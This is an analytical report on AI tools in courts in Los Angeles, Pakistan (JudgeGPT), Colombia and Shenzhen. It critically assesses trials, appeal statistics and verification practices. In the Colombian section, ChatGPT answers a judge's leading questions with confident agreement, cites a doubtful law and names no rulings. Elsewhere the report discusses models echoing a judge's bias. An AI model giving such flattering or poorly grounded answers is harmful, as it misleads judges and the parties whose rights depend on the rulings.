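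Some errors are undetectable to both the assistant and the reviewer, because the file in a default case contains what the plaintiff chose to submit. If the defendant settled the account years ago, or is the wrong person with the same name, the proof is probably at the defendant's home. The judgment may therefore be wrong even when every requirement is satisfied and supported by a correct quote.

The participants were students who had never reviewed such cases. Court staff have often handled hundreds, and may be better at spotting a bad recommendation or more tempted to approve a familiar one without checking it. The questions were also unusually well suited to citations, because most could be answered from a page in the file. The results are therefore weak evidence about the draft rulings that the same court is testing separately with half a dozen civil judges, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI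 pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) describes.

Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced new funding in August to pilot and evaluate the Default Assistant in real court settings, and Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court. In the trial, each student reviewed 84 requirements in one evening, and the assistant would have been wrong on about six. At the present pace, a research attorney would review that many in about an hour. After some months of mostly correct recommendations, she may have learned where the assistant tends to go wrong, or may have stopped opening the cited pages.

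## JudgeGPT in Pakistan: a field experiment with 1,559 judges

All the students in the Los Angeles trial received the same training, so it could not show whether training matters. European legislation on AI literacy assumes that it does. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that assumption with 1,559 judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judges. It is probably the largest such test in any court system.

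Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Before the trial, participants decided more than 100 cases a month on average, and only about a quarter were familiar with LLMs. The researchers worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. They built the AI assistant, and Ash taught the courses, so they were evaluating their own work.

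### An assistant with footnotes

The assistant, JudgeGPT, is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It draws on 129,235 documents, of which 943 are statutes and the rest court rulings. The researchers cut them into passages of about 1,000 tokens. When a judge asks a question, the system works as follows:

1. It turns the question into search terms.
2. A keyword search ranks the passages by how well their words match these terms and returns the top ten.
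3. The software adds the ten passages to the question, along with a hidden instruction to cite only cases from the material provided.
4. The model writes an answer with footnotes. The judge can open each footnote and read the passage behind it.

The Default Assistant in Los Angeles deletes any quotation that its code cannot find in the file. Mehmood and colleagues describe no such filter in JudgeGPT. They describe only the instruction, which a model may fail to follow. The footnotes also cite the law, not the evidence. In the debt case, JudgeGPT could show the judge a ruling on how to count the four years, but it could not use the receipt on page 31 unless she pasted that page into the chat.

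A keyword search can also miss the most relevant ruling. If a judge asks about "limitation" and the leading case uses only the term "time-barred", that case may not reach the top ten, and the judge could not tell from the footnotes that it was missing.

### Six evenings on Zoom

The researchers assigned judges to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
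| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, held in the evening after court hours. Judges learned what a language model is and saw examples of helpful and problematic answers. The lectures also covered bias and hallucination, which is when a model makes up content such as citations. Judges then practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, with repeated reminders to read the source, verify the answer and check it again. The course recommended the tool for improving and summarising text, but warned against asking it broad legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because the model is especially likely to hallucinate on these.

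The general course covered legal research tools, machine learning and the limits and biases of AI, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. Under the trial's analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), these judges' version of the tool was to carry a notice about hallucinations. The trial therefore compares practice in using and checking one tool with more general advice.

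The plan also shows that the judges were randomly assigned in two separate rounds. In February 2024, the researchers assigned 487 of 979 volunteers to receive the tool and the targeted course immediately and the other 492 to wait until September. Another 580 judges signed up later, and in October the researchers assigned 218 to targeted training, 180 to general training and 182 to a control group. Of the judges given targeted training, only those 218 were randomized together with the general training and control groups.

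In the survey, targeted training raised the share of judges who called themselves frequent users of generative AI by about 13 percentage points. The increase was 21 points among the 487 early volunteers but only 8 among the 218, with a margin of error of 13 points. The early volunteers may simply have been keener. In the control group, 55 percent called themselves frequent users, so many judges without JudgeGPT were evidently using other generative AI tools.

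### Four times as many prompts

Forty weeks after receiving access, judges with targeted training had sent JudgeGPT an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges with general training. Over the whole period the gap looks wider, at 212 prompts against 25, but that comparison is less fair because many judges with targeted training had the tool for almost a year longer.

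Some of the extra prompts were homework, since the targeted course set assignments that required AI and the general course did not. Active users sent an average of 76 prompts each in March 2024, during the first course, and 26 in August. But homework can't explain the whole difference, because the gap between the groups kept growing long after the lectures ended.

The number of people who logged in to JudgeGPT at least once during the month fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 of about 1,500 account holders in May 2026. These figures come from the cost tables of Mehmood and colleagues, who nevertheless describe the use as sustained. The judges may have learned that the tool was little help, or switched to a better one. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out that JudgeGPT ran on a model from before the current generation of reasoning models.

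### The 6.3 percent

The official statistics count resolved cases by district and not by judge. The researchers therefore calculated, for each district, the share of its judges who had received the tool and the targeted course in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases that year, compared with earlier years. By their estimate, a district in which every judge had received both would have resolved 9,239 more cases. In the median district the share was about 20 percent, which gives

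$$0.20 \times 9{,}239 \approx 1{,}848$$

extra cases, or 6.3 percent of the average of 29,200. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1,600 to 2,100.

That interval makes the result look more certain than it is. In the summary statistics, the "share" of treated judges has an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. Either the table or the variable itself is wrong. If it is the variable, the figure of 1,848 could be badly wrong.

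The draw also decided only which volunteers received the tool first, not how many judges in a district volunteered, and a district's share of trained judges depends on both. A district with many eager judges might have sped up anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, which is somewhat reassuring. But 2024 was an unusual year, with cases closed nationwide rising by half, from 3.3 to 5.0 million. When the analysis uses the number of trained judges instead of their share, the effect is still positive but narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance once all the controls are included.

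The effect is also surprisingly large. In a district with 20 judges, training 20 percent means training four, so each would have resolved about 460 extra cases in 2024, roughly a third more than before. The trained judges each sent JudgeGPT a little over 200 prompts in 40 weeks, so every prompt, including the homework, would have had to produce about two additional resolved cases. This isn't impossible, since one good template can serve for a dozen similar orders, but establishing it would take strong evidence. The widely reported return of $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same estimate and leaves out the cost of the staff who built and maintained the tool.

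The court statistics also cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the tool, because everyone in the first wave received both. The Decoder reports that most of the gains disappear without training. The trial supports this claim for judges' use of JudgeGPT, but it produced no estimate of how many cases judges with general training resolved.

### Why few appeals prove little

Faster courts could be making more mistakes, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals within the same court, which a different judge hears. On average, parties appealed 19.4 of every 1,000 resolved cases. At a treated share of 20 percent, the researchers estimate a decrease of less than 0.2 appeals per 1,000 cases, with a confidence interval that includes zero. They call this result suggestive. They could not yet study how often higher courts reversed these rulings, because such appeals take years.

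An appeal rate is a poor substitute for a count of errors. An error leads to an appeal only if someone notices it, considers it worth contesting and can afford to appeal. A debtor who never came to court will rarely appeal over a claim filed 37 days late, and if a ruling misdescribes a precedent, the losing side may not check the precedent. People also appeal against correct rulings, and some appeals against rulings from late 2024 will appear only in the statistics for 2025.

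The mix of cases can also change the appeal rate. If an average district resolved 1,848 extra cases, all so simple that nobody appealed, the rate would fall from 19.4 to 18.2 per 1,000 even if no ruling improved. The actual decrease was much smaller, so if the extra cases really were this simple, appeals in the remaining cases must have risen by about one per 1,000. The study does not report how difficult the extra cases were, so its figures can't rule this out.

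### Better writing, according to GPT

The researchers also collected judgments that participants had written before and after the courses. GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later judgment higher in 42 percent of comparisons in the control group and about 59 percent among judges who received targeted training.

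The 17-percentage-point difference has a confidence interval from roughly zero to 34, and the analysis covers only 259 judges. In this sample, being assigned JudgeGPT only weakly predicted using it. A test designed for such situations could not rule out that the tool had no effect on the writing. For judges with general training, the estimated improvement was larger, at 40 points, but so uncertain that it could easily be zero. According to an appendix to the study, access without proper training may lower the quality of opinions. The results don't show this, or that the targeted course improved writing more than the general one did.

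To check GPT's verdicts, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which had come first. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT 70.6 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0 percent). Both rates were above the 50 percent expected by chance, but the lawyers still disagreed with GPT and with each other more than a quarter of the time.

The lawyers and GPT compared the texts of the judgments without the case files. This was enough to assess whether a judgment presented the facts clearly, but not whether it had left out a payment. GPT-4o gave high marks to the judgments that the Polish jury failed. The lawyers' check makes such a mismatch less likely here, but a judge who used JudgeGPT to polish a mistaken ruling could still have scored better than before.

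### What the judges asked for

Because the researchers ran the platform, they could also study the prompts judges typed into it. They had a language model use these prompts to sort each conversation by task. The table shows the average across 805 judges.

| Task | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| Open legal questions | 39.7% |
| Improving existing text | 16.7% |
| Drafting new text | 15.2% |
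| Finding statutes or precedents | 11.8% |
| Help with the decision | 7.8% |
| Summarising or questioning a pasted document | 4.2% |
| Personal and other | 2.0% |
| Critique of arguments | 1.5% |
| Translation | 1.1% |

One judge described a dispute to JudgeGPT in a few lines and asked what the outcome should be. A man had sued his brother over the accounts of a business, claiming that their late father had owned it, while the brother said he had founded it himself. JudgeGPT's footnotes could help the judge check the law on accounts between brothers, but determining who founded the business required evidence that she had not entered.

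Judges used JudgeGPT for critique less often than for any other legal task except translation. That is a pity, because a judge who asks for the weaknesses in her own draft has already formed a view and can test each objection against a case she knows.

The researchers also sorted conversations by how much the judge left to the AI. They call it "substantive AI delegation" when a judge gives the AI little beyond the facts and asks it to choose the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion. This includes a request to write a judgment from the facts alone, but not a request to draft an order after the judge has decided to acquit. On average, 18 percent of a judge's conversations involved substantive delegation. Users held about 135,000 conversations up to May 2026, so the same share of the total would be roughly 24,000.

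Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is a fair description of most conversations, but the 18 percent classified as delegation is a large minority when the task is deciding a case. The figure could also be too high or too low, because the classification was based on neither JudgeGPT's answers nor what the judges did with them. A judge counts as delegating if she requested a full judgment and then rewrote every line, and as seeking information if she asked an abstract question and copied the answer into her ruling. The researchers had lawyers check the measure of writing quality, but they report no such check of this classification.

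### Safer requests, but more of them

These logs provide the clearest evidence that training changed how judges used the AI, not just how much. Compared with general training, targeted training increased the share of conversations about improving and summarising text and reduced the share of open legal questions. Judges also more often made the decision themselves and had JudgeGPT put it into words. The researchers do not mention a fall in substantive delegation.

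This shift is sensible by Fok and Weld's standard. A judge who asks for better grammar knows what she meant to write and can compare the two versions in a minute. She can check a summary against the original, although she would have to read all of it to discover an omission. The answer to an open legal question takes the most work to verify. She can check the footnotes, but to be sure that no other precedent contradicts the answer, she has to do the research she wanted to avoid.

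A smaller share of risky questions can still mean a larger number of them. If 40 percent of a trained judge's 200 prompts were open legal questions, she asked about 80 of them, which is more than the total number of prompts from the average judge with general training. Whether this led to more errors depends on how carefully she checked the answers.

### No record of anyone opening a footnote

Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often judges opened the footnotes, how many wrong answers they caught or how often JudgeGPT hallucinated. In surveys, the researchers asked judges whether they supported AI in their work and expected the course to make them more productive, but not what they understood about the tool. In 2024, the Supreme Court of Pakistan cautioned judges to verify every reference JudgeGPT gave them, but the published results do not show whether they did.

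The move away from open questions may reflect some understanding of where the tool tends to fail, or judges may simply be doing what their teacher told them. A task the course had not covered would help distinguish the two. For example, JudgeGPT's collection contains only rulings and statutes, so a judge who understands why hallucinations occur would be wary if it named a leading textbook on evidence, while a judge who had only memorised a list of risky tasks might not be.

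The chat histories could provide some of the missing evidence. A program could check whether each case JudgeGPT cited is in the collection, which would give a first estimate of how often it invented cases. Lawyers could then read a sample of the real citations and check whether each passage supports the claim. To test whether training helps judges catch such errors, the researchers could show judges from both courses the same answers, some with a footnote that contradicts the text, and record which footnotes they open and which answers they reject.

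## Colombia: a judge's questions to ChatGPT and the Constitutional Court's answer

In January 2023, a labour judge in the Colombian city of Cartagena copied his questions to ChatGPT, and its answers, into a public judgment, whereas the judges in Pakistan had typed their questions into a private chat. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which by then had some experience with legal software of its own, had to decide whether the judgment could stand.

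### From Prometea to PretorIA

The Court had earlier tried out Prometea, an Argentine system that drafts legal opinions from past cases. It matches a new file with earlier ones of the same type and proposes the template that fits them. An official then signs, edits or rejects the draft. Because the wording comes from a template, Prometea is unlikely to invent a precedent and more likely to propose a sound text for a case it doesn't fit.

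A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret, though it is a natural selling point for such a system. Suppose an office receives 100 files, of which 90 are routine and ten contain an unusual fact. The software picks the right template for all the routine files and half of the unusual ones, so 95 drafts are correct. An official who reads every file carefully will accept 95 drafts, while a colleague who signs everything unread will accept 100, so the rate rises when users check less. If the office sends the system only routine files, even the careful official will accept every draft, and nobody will learn how it handles unusual ones. To find out whether a high rate reflects good drafts, poor checking or easy files, the office could have someone write opinions for a sample of files without seeing the drafts, and then compare the two.

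The Court went on to build PretorIA, a more modest tool that works on *tutelas*, fast-track claims by people who say that someone has violated their fundamental rights. Lower courts send their tutela rulings to the Constitutional Court, which selects some for review. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), its ruling on the Cartagena case, puts the number sent at more than 3,400 a day. PretorIA searches these rulings for words and phrases, labels them by features such as the place of origin, the right at stake and the judge's decision, and draws charts and maps of the results. It doesn't select cases, rank them or write anything.

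PretorIA is explainable in a practical sense. If it labels a ruling as a health case involving a child, a member of staff can check the label by reading the ruling, without knowing anything about the algorithm. A missing label is harder to notice because a filtered search will not show the ruling. The Court has a safeguard because its interns and assistants also analyse each tutela and record its main features on a form. Comparing the forms with the labels would show how often PretorIA is wrong, but the Court's description of the system does not include an error rate.

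### Four questions about a child's therapy

The Cartagena case concerned a boy with autism, to whom the Court gave the pseudonym Emilio. His mother, who lived in extreme poverty, asked their health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and to pay for transport to it. The insurer replied that autism is not in itself a mental or intellectual disability, and that specialists would have to assess the boy before he could get a disability certificate. In December 2022, a municipal court ordered the insurer to pay for the transport and to waive the fees for as long as the parents could not afford them. The insurer appealed.

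The appeal went to the labour judge, whom La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* names as Juan Manuel Padilla. On 30 January 2023 he upheld the order, because the fees were a barrier to treatment and the insurer had not shown that the mother could pay them. He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", and reproduced four questions to ChatGPT with its answers. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

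| Padilla's question | ChatGPT's answer, in short | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Is a child with autism exempt from fees for therapy? | Yes | Law 1753 of 2015 |
| Should courts grant tutelas in these cases? | Probably, if the fees affect the child's right to health, but every case is different | None |
| Is charging the fee a barrier to health care? | Yes, in some cases, especially for poor families | "The rules in Colombia", without a number |
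| Has the Constitutional Court decided similar cases favourably? | Yes | No ruling named |

Only ChatGPT's first answer cites a law that a reader can look up, Law 1753 of 2015. That law exists, but it is Colombia's national development plan for 2014 to 2018. When the Constitutional Court later confirmed that the boy was exempt, it relied on two other laws, from 2011 and 2013, and a decree from 2022. ChatGPT therefore gave the right result on a doubtful legal basis. Padilla had written that the purpose of using AI was to save drafting time, after corroborating the information, but the reference to Law 1753 stayed in the judgment.

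The fourth answer is worse in one respect, because it contains nothing to check. Padilla could have asked for the names of the rulings and read them. If GPT-3.5 had invented some, he would have had a chance to notice.

His questions also invited agreement. None of them mentioned the main legal dispute, which was the insurer's argument that autism alone does not count as a disability. ChatGPT's first answer assumes that it does. Padilla would have learned more by asking for the best argument that a child without a disability certificate has to pay, and then testing his own reasons against it.

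ChatGPT's answers added a different ground for the same result. Padilla had upheld the waiver because the family was poor, whereas ChatGPT said the boy was exempt because of his diagnosis. If his mother found a well-paid job, the insurer could start charging again on Padilla's ground but not on ChatGPT's. The judgment presents both grounds, and a reader can't tell whether Padilla noticed the difference.

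### Why the judgment stood

The Constitutional Court initially passed over the case, but took it up after two of its justices and the national ombudsman pressed for a review. It ruled on 2 August 2024. The Court asked whether a human judge had really decided the appeal, and whether he had given proper reasons or merely repeated fabricated output from a machine.

The Court found no violation of due process, essentially because Padilla had used ChatGPT after he had made and justified his decision. It relied on the order of the judgment, in which Padilla stated the position he would defend, then the constitutional provisions, a precedent with matching facts, and his conclusion that the fees were a barrier to care, all before turning to ChatGPT. He also testified that he had already decided when he consulted it.

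The order of a text is weak evidence of the order in which its author thought. Padilla's judgment could have looked the same if he had asked ChatGPT first and written it afterwards. His testimony, however sincere, has the same weakness as the *Loomis* judge's assurance that COMPAS had made no difference.

The history of the case provides better evidence. The municipal court had reached the same result less than eight weeks earlier, also because the family could not afford the fees. Padilla had that ruling in front of him, so he could easily have reached his decision without ChatGPT. A judge who hears a case first has no earlier ruling to cite, so the Court's test would depend almost entirely on her own account and the layout of her text.

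Deciding before consulting ChatGPT is still a sensible guard against anchoring, but it helps a judge find her own mistakes only if she is willing to change her mind afterwards. Padilla asked it to support a decision he had already made, and it is hard to see which answer would have led him to reconsider.

The Constitutional Court found two gaps in the boy's protection. The lower courts had ordered transport only to his therapies, so his mother was still paying for trips to the neurologist, the psychiatrist and the geneticist. Clinics also kept asking her for fees, because the insurer had not told them about the exemption. Neither gap was related to ChatGPT, as none of Padilla's four questions concerned transport or the clinics. The Court extended the transport to all the boy's treatment and ordered the insurer to inform the clinics.

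### What judges may use AI for

The Court also set limits for future cases. A judge must be human, and a decision that an AI system makes without a judge's own assessment is invalid. A judge violates due process if she lets AI replace her reasoning when she interprets the facts, weighs the evidence or justifies the result.

The Corte Constitucional accepts AI for administrative work, for support such as finding case law and spotting recurring topics, and for correcting and summarising texts, as long as someone in the judiciary checks the result. It cites PretorIA as an example of acceptable support. These uses must not involve creating content, interpreting facts or deciding cases.

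On a strict reading, these limits would exclude most of the draft rulings that LLMs now write. They would cause problems even for Prometea, since choosing a template for a case comes close to proposing how to decide it. They also seem to exclude what Padilla did, because ChatGPT's answers were new text about how to resolve the dispute. His judgment survived because of the timing, not because this use was approved.

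The Court's ruling is less clear about the timing of AI use in general. Elsewhere, the Court expects AI to help in a first stage of searching, analysing and summarising information, which would normally come before the decision. A judge who used AI this way could not defend her ruling as Padilla did. She would have to show that she had done the reasoning herself, and the Court doesn't explain what would count as proof.

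### Checking the answers

The Court requires judges who rely on AI to meet a high standard of verification, for example by checking the sources, consulting legal scholarship and looking for case law that supports the answer. It does not accept a heavy backlog as an excuse for putting unchecked AI text into a ruling. If a judge overlooks something the system made up, her reasons may be false in the legal sense, which can violate due process. In *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, Losano (2026) asks whether the judge who signs or the maker of the program is responsible for errors in such a judgment.

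A judge can check a statute or a precedent in a few minutes. The Court also requires users to make sure that a model's training data are recent, sufficient and relevant to Colombia, but a judge with a ChatGPT account cannot inspect those data. The Court concluded that GPT-3.5 did not meet this requirement.

The Colombian Court asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for a report on the software and quoted it at length, whereas the Wisconsin Supreme Court had refused a brief from the maker of COMPAS. OpenAI explained how the model predicts words and why its answers can be false. The Court also quoted OpenAI's terms of use, which prohibit using output about a person for decisions with legal consequences for that person. OpenAI's explanation is clear and accurate, and it gives a judge good reason to distrust ChatGPT in general. But like the cautions about COMPAS, it doesn't help her pick out the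 wrong answer, so she has to look up Law 1753 itself to find the problem with it.

In March 2024, the Court also ran a small experiment in which three staff members put Padilla's questions to GPT-3.5 from separate devices and accounts. One used his exact words, another added that he was a labour judge in Colombia, and the third claimed to be a law student. ChatGPT had answered Padilla's first question with a plain yes, but it told the supposed student that the exemption "may depend on various factors", including the type of service, the insurance scheme and a doctor's recommendation. It also suggested looking at Law 1751 of 2015, the statute on the right to health, whose number differs from that of Padilla's law by one digit.

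The experiment included only one attempt per version, more than a year after the judgment, so it can't show whether the student's introduction, a software update or chance made the difference. The cause hardly matters to a judge, because if a firm yes turns into "it depends" when she rewords the question, she knows she has to research the point herself. The test takes two minutes and requires no technical knowledge. It is less useful when the answers agree, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

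### From the ruling to guidelines

The Court listed twelve principles for judges and their staff, including transparency, responsibility, privacy, verification and human control. It gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers the courts, four months to issue guidelines on generative AI, and told it to continue training judges in the technology's benefits and risks. In September 2024, the council sent the ruling and a plain-language explainer to everyone who works in the judiciary (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). It issued its guidelines in December.

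Nobody seems to have known at the time how well judges handled such tools. Karisma and El Veinte (2024), two Colombian civil society groups, told the Court that there were no figures on how effective digital technology had been in the judicial system, and so no evidence that the tools in use were suitable. The Court's own experiment tested ChatGPT but not the people who use it. The council could cheaply fill part of this gap by giving judges the four answers ChatGPT gave Padilla during its courses and counting how many look up Law 1753.

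Colombian courts have since dealt with a cruder error. El Cronista's *Es oficial la Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados* reports that in 2026 the Supreme Court, the country's highest court for civil cases, sanctioned a lawyer who had filed a document containing non-existent legal information from an AI system. A reader can catch that error by searching for the information and finding nothing. A search for Law 1753 would find a real law, and someone would have to read it to see that it is a strange source for an exemption from therapy fees.

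### What disclosure reveals about the judge

The Corte Constitucional found that Padilla had respected the boy's privacy, since he entered no personal data, but had not fully met the principles of transparency and responsibility. The second finding may seem harsh, given that he printed every question and answer. Few judges have disclosed so much about their use of AI, and this allowed the Court to repeat his questions and other readers to check whether he had the law right.

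It shows much less about what he understood. The printed answers prove that he received them, but not that he compared them with the statutes or noticed that they changed the ground for the waiver. A general assurance wouldn't help either, because two judges might both write, "I consulted ChatGPT and verified its answer", even if one read the law and the other only checked that it exists.

A more useful disclosure would record what the judge checked and what she changed. For example, she might write, "ChatGPT cited Law 1753 of 2015. I have read it and rely on Law 1618 of 2013 instead." The parties could then confirm that she caught a specific error. This would take her a few more minutes per answer and would still not reveal the errors she missed.

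Disclosure also carries a risk for the judge. Padilla's openness led to press coverage abroad, an order to testify and a review by the Constitutional Court. If he had pasted in the same paragraphs without mentioning ChatGPT, probably nobody would have asked him about them.

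## Shenzhen: a court system that drafts judgments

The judge in Cartagena used ChatGPT on his own initiative, whereas the courts in Shenzhen, a city of about 18 million people in southern China, have built a language model into their case system. Judges there can have it write the reasoning of their judgments. By June 2026 the model had been used in more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026) summarises the court's own white paper, which counts over 700,000 cases and 678,000 documents by the end of August.

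### From the file to the draft

The system went live on 28 June 2024, first for civil and commercial cases and later for administrative and criminal ones. It covers 85 procedures, from filing to the final document. A civil case goes through it roughly like this:

1. The software checks whether the application meets the filing requirements.
2. It extracts the parties, dates, sums and evidence from the electronic file and makes an index.
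3. Before the hearing, it summarises the facts, lists the disputed issues and suggests questions for the judge to ask.
4. After the hearing, the judge reaches a preliminary decision.
5. The model writes reasons for that decision.
6. The judge revises the text and issues the judgment.

The developers started from a leading Chinese LLM of the time, which 第一财经 does not name, and trained it further on statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and answers from the courts' question service. At launch the model was about as large as GPT-3.5. They have since upgraded it repeatedly and added other base models.

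Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, is the system's closest outside observer, though he is not entirely an outsider, since 吴 also identifies him as deputy head of a Justice Ministry laboratory. He interviewed about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024. He favours the system but has also raised the most interesting objection to it.

### What the judge decides before the model writes

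According to the white paper, the judge must find the facts, choose the law and decide the result, and the software may not offer a conclusion at the push of a button. *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet by the secretariat of Hong Kong's legislature (立法會秘書處), adds that the system flags doubtful matters for the judge to resolve and drafts from the result she has chosen. Liu Zhuang mentions only a preliminary decision. These accounts leave open whether the judge must enter a finding on each disputed issue before the software will draft.

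That detail makes a large difference. In the supermarket case, one judge might enter that an employee mopped 20 minutes before the fall, that it was raining, and that the shop still took reasonable care. The model then puts her reasons into words. Another judge might enter only "claim dismissed" and receive grounds she never considered. In both cases the judge chose the winner, so the outcome does not depend on hidden reasoning in the model. But the second draft may still misstate the judge's reasons.

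The system retrieves legal texts before it writes. According to the white paper, users can trace this material to its source, which helps a judge check the law. In the debt case, a judge would also need page references to the evidence. The Default Assistant in Los Angeles provides these, but neither 第一财经 nor the Hong Kong fact sheet mentions them for the Shenzhen system.

Liu Zhuang thinks the risk of invented law is very low. He argues that Chinese judgments reason from statutes rather than earlier cases, and that a model which looks up a statute hardly ever gets it wrong. Many judges told him the same. However, Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, reports that on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI, models predicted sentences remarkably well but did much worse when they had to cite the applicable article or apply it. The two claims are compatible, because looking up a statute prevents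 misquotation but doesn't ensure that the model has picked the right one, even when the law is real, as it was in the Cartagena judgment.

The court logs the system's analysis, the judge's decision points and related operations. It is unclear whether the log keeps both the draft and the final text, which would show what the judge changed.

### A decision based on a summary

Shenzhen judges decide a case before the model drafts the judgment, which should protect them from anchoring on its result. In a California pilot, the draft can arrive before the judge has decided. But before deciding, a Shenzhen judge may have read the model's summary, worked from its list of issues and asked its questions at the hearing.

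Suppose the software misses the receipt on page 31 in the debt case. The summary gives December 2018 as the date of the last payment, and none of the suggested questions concerns a later payment. Unless the lender's lawyer brings up the receipt, the judge concludes that the claim is late, and the model writes clear reasons for that. She has made every decision herself, as the rules require, but a good claim fails because the software missed the receipt.

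The summary also has advantages. The white paper reports that organising a file could take a whole day but now takes tens of minutes in some cases, after which the judge checks and adds to the result. A senior judge told Liu Zhuang that in complicated company cases he might overlook details even if he wrote everything down, whereas the AI does not forget. A model may still leave out something it has read.

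Liu and Li (2024) argue in *How do judges use large language models?* that the model may reinforce whatever the judge already believed, because it writes a well-organised argument for the result she gives it. A judge who has to write out her own reasons may discover that they do not support the result. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) reports that the system cut the time for preparing a document from an hour to under five minutes. Much of that hour probably went on routine writing, but a judge may sometimes have realised while writing that she was wrong.

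Liu and Li tested this "echo of bias" hypothesis in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. In 2026, Liu Zhuang said there was still not enough evidence to confirm it. His interviews also suggest the effect would be uneven. Some judges who handle small loans had little interest in the system because their cases rarely require complex reasoning, while some judges in company cases already used it to write their reasons.

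### The Supreme People's Court's rules

China's national rules on AI in the courts date from December 2022, before the Shenzhen system existed. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) issued them as an opinion, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022). Under these rules, AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its results are only for reference, and the person who decides the case bears the responsibility. Users may choose whether to accept AI assistance and may stop using it at any time.

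The opinions also require transparency. The responsible bodies must be able to review and assess how a system collects data, processes legal language and reaches its suggestions, and its makers must present these processes in an "explainable, testable and verifiable" way. When a court puts a product into use, an easily understandable statement must describe its functions, performance and limits.

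So reviewers get the explanation of how the system reaches its results, while a judge can expect general information about the software, like that on a product label. She might learn that it reads handwritten receipts badly, and would then know to check the receipts herself. But the opinions do not require an explanation of the particular draft in front of her, and they do not mention telling the parties that a model wrote it.

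Official warnings have become more specific since then. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness. AsiaNews' *A Shenzhen tribunali più efficienti con l'AI* reports that in April the Shenzhen court issued guidelines that bar AI from making final decisions and list shifting responsibility as a risk.

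A warning of this kind works better if judges know how such a system fails. According to *China*, a country profile by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, AI training in the Chinese justice system is neither mandatory nor systematic. In Shenzhen, 40 judges helped develop the system and more than 300 helped test it, so some of them probably know its weaknesses well. Judges elsewhere will lack that experience. By September 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces were trying out the system's functions, and a nationwide rollout was to follow (第一现场's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026)).

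### Three cases a day

All the figures on the system's results come from the court. Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Assuming 250 eight-hour working days a year, a judge had about two hours and 40 minutes per case, down from about four hours in 2024. That time had to cover the file, the hearing, the decision and any check of the draft.

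The court also reports that the appeal rate fell by 48 percent and the rate at which higher courts changed rulings or sent them back fell by 65 percent. The second figure is more informative than anything available from Pakistan, because another court reviewed these cases. But part of that drop may come from there being fewer appeals. Suppose that out of 1,000 rulings, the parties used to appeal 100 and win 20. If they now appeal 52 and win seven, both rates have fallen by about as much as in Shenzhen, but the share of appeals that succeed has fallen only from 20 to 13 percent.

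The other difficulty is that appeals from the city's 11 district courts go to the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which built the system and also uses it. If the software misses page 31 at trial, it may miss it again on appeal, and the court will record the ruling as upheld.

The white paper names changes in case management, more specialised courts and efforts to motivate staff as causes alongside the technology, so the figures can't show how much the drafts contributed. Neither 第一财经 nor the Hong Kong fact sheet gives an error rate for the drafts.

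Liu Zhuang proposes publishing every judgment to counter public distrust. Chinese courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025. Full publication would let outsiders look for weak reasoning and compare similar cases, but they would also need the drafts and logs to see what the judges had checked.

### Similar cases and unusual sentences

Chinese courts used software to guide decisions well before the Shenzhen system. According to a 2023 report on the courts' digital development, cited by Sprick, over 97 percent of courts used tools that suggest similar cases and 91 percent used tools that assist with sentencing. These figures count courts, so they do not measure how many judges open the suggestions or change their minds because of them. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes the Same Type Case Reference system, which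 finds and analyses comparable cases and also drafts judgments.

A judge can read a suggested case and compare it with her own, but she can't see how the software chose it. If 30 earlier cases match and the screen shows the five most severe, the selection may be misleading even if each case is a fair comparison.

A deviation warning gives the judge less to work with. In a hypothetical system, the software finds 200 earlier thefts with similar facts, 90 percent of which led to sentences between eight and 14 months, and flags any new sentence outside that range. This helps catch typing errors, such as 50 months instead of five. But if the judge intends five months because the thief returned everything the next morning, she learns only that the sentence is unusual. If the software does not record whether a thief returned the goods, its comparison omits the reason for her sentence.

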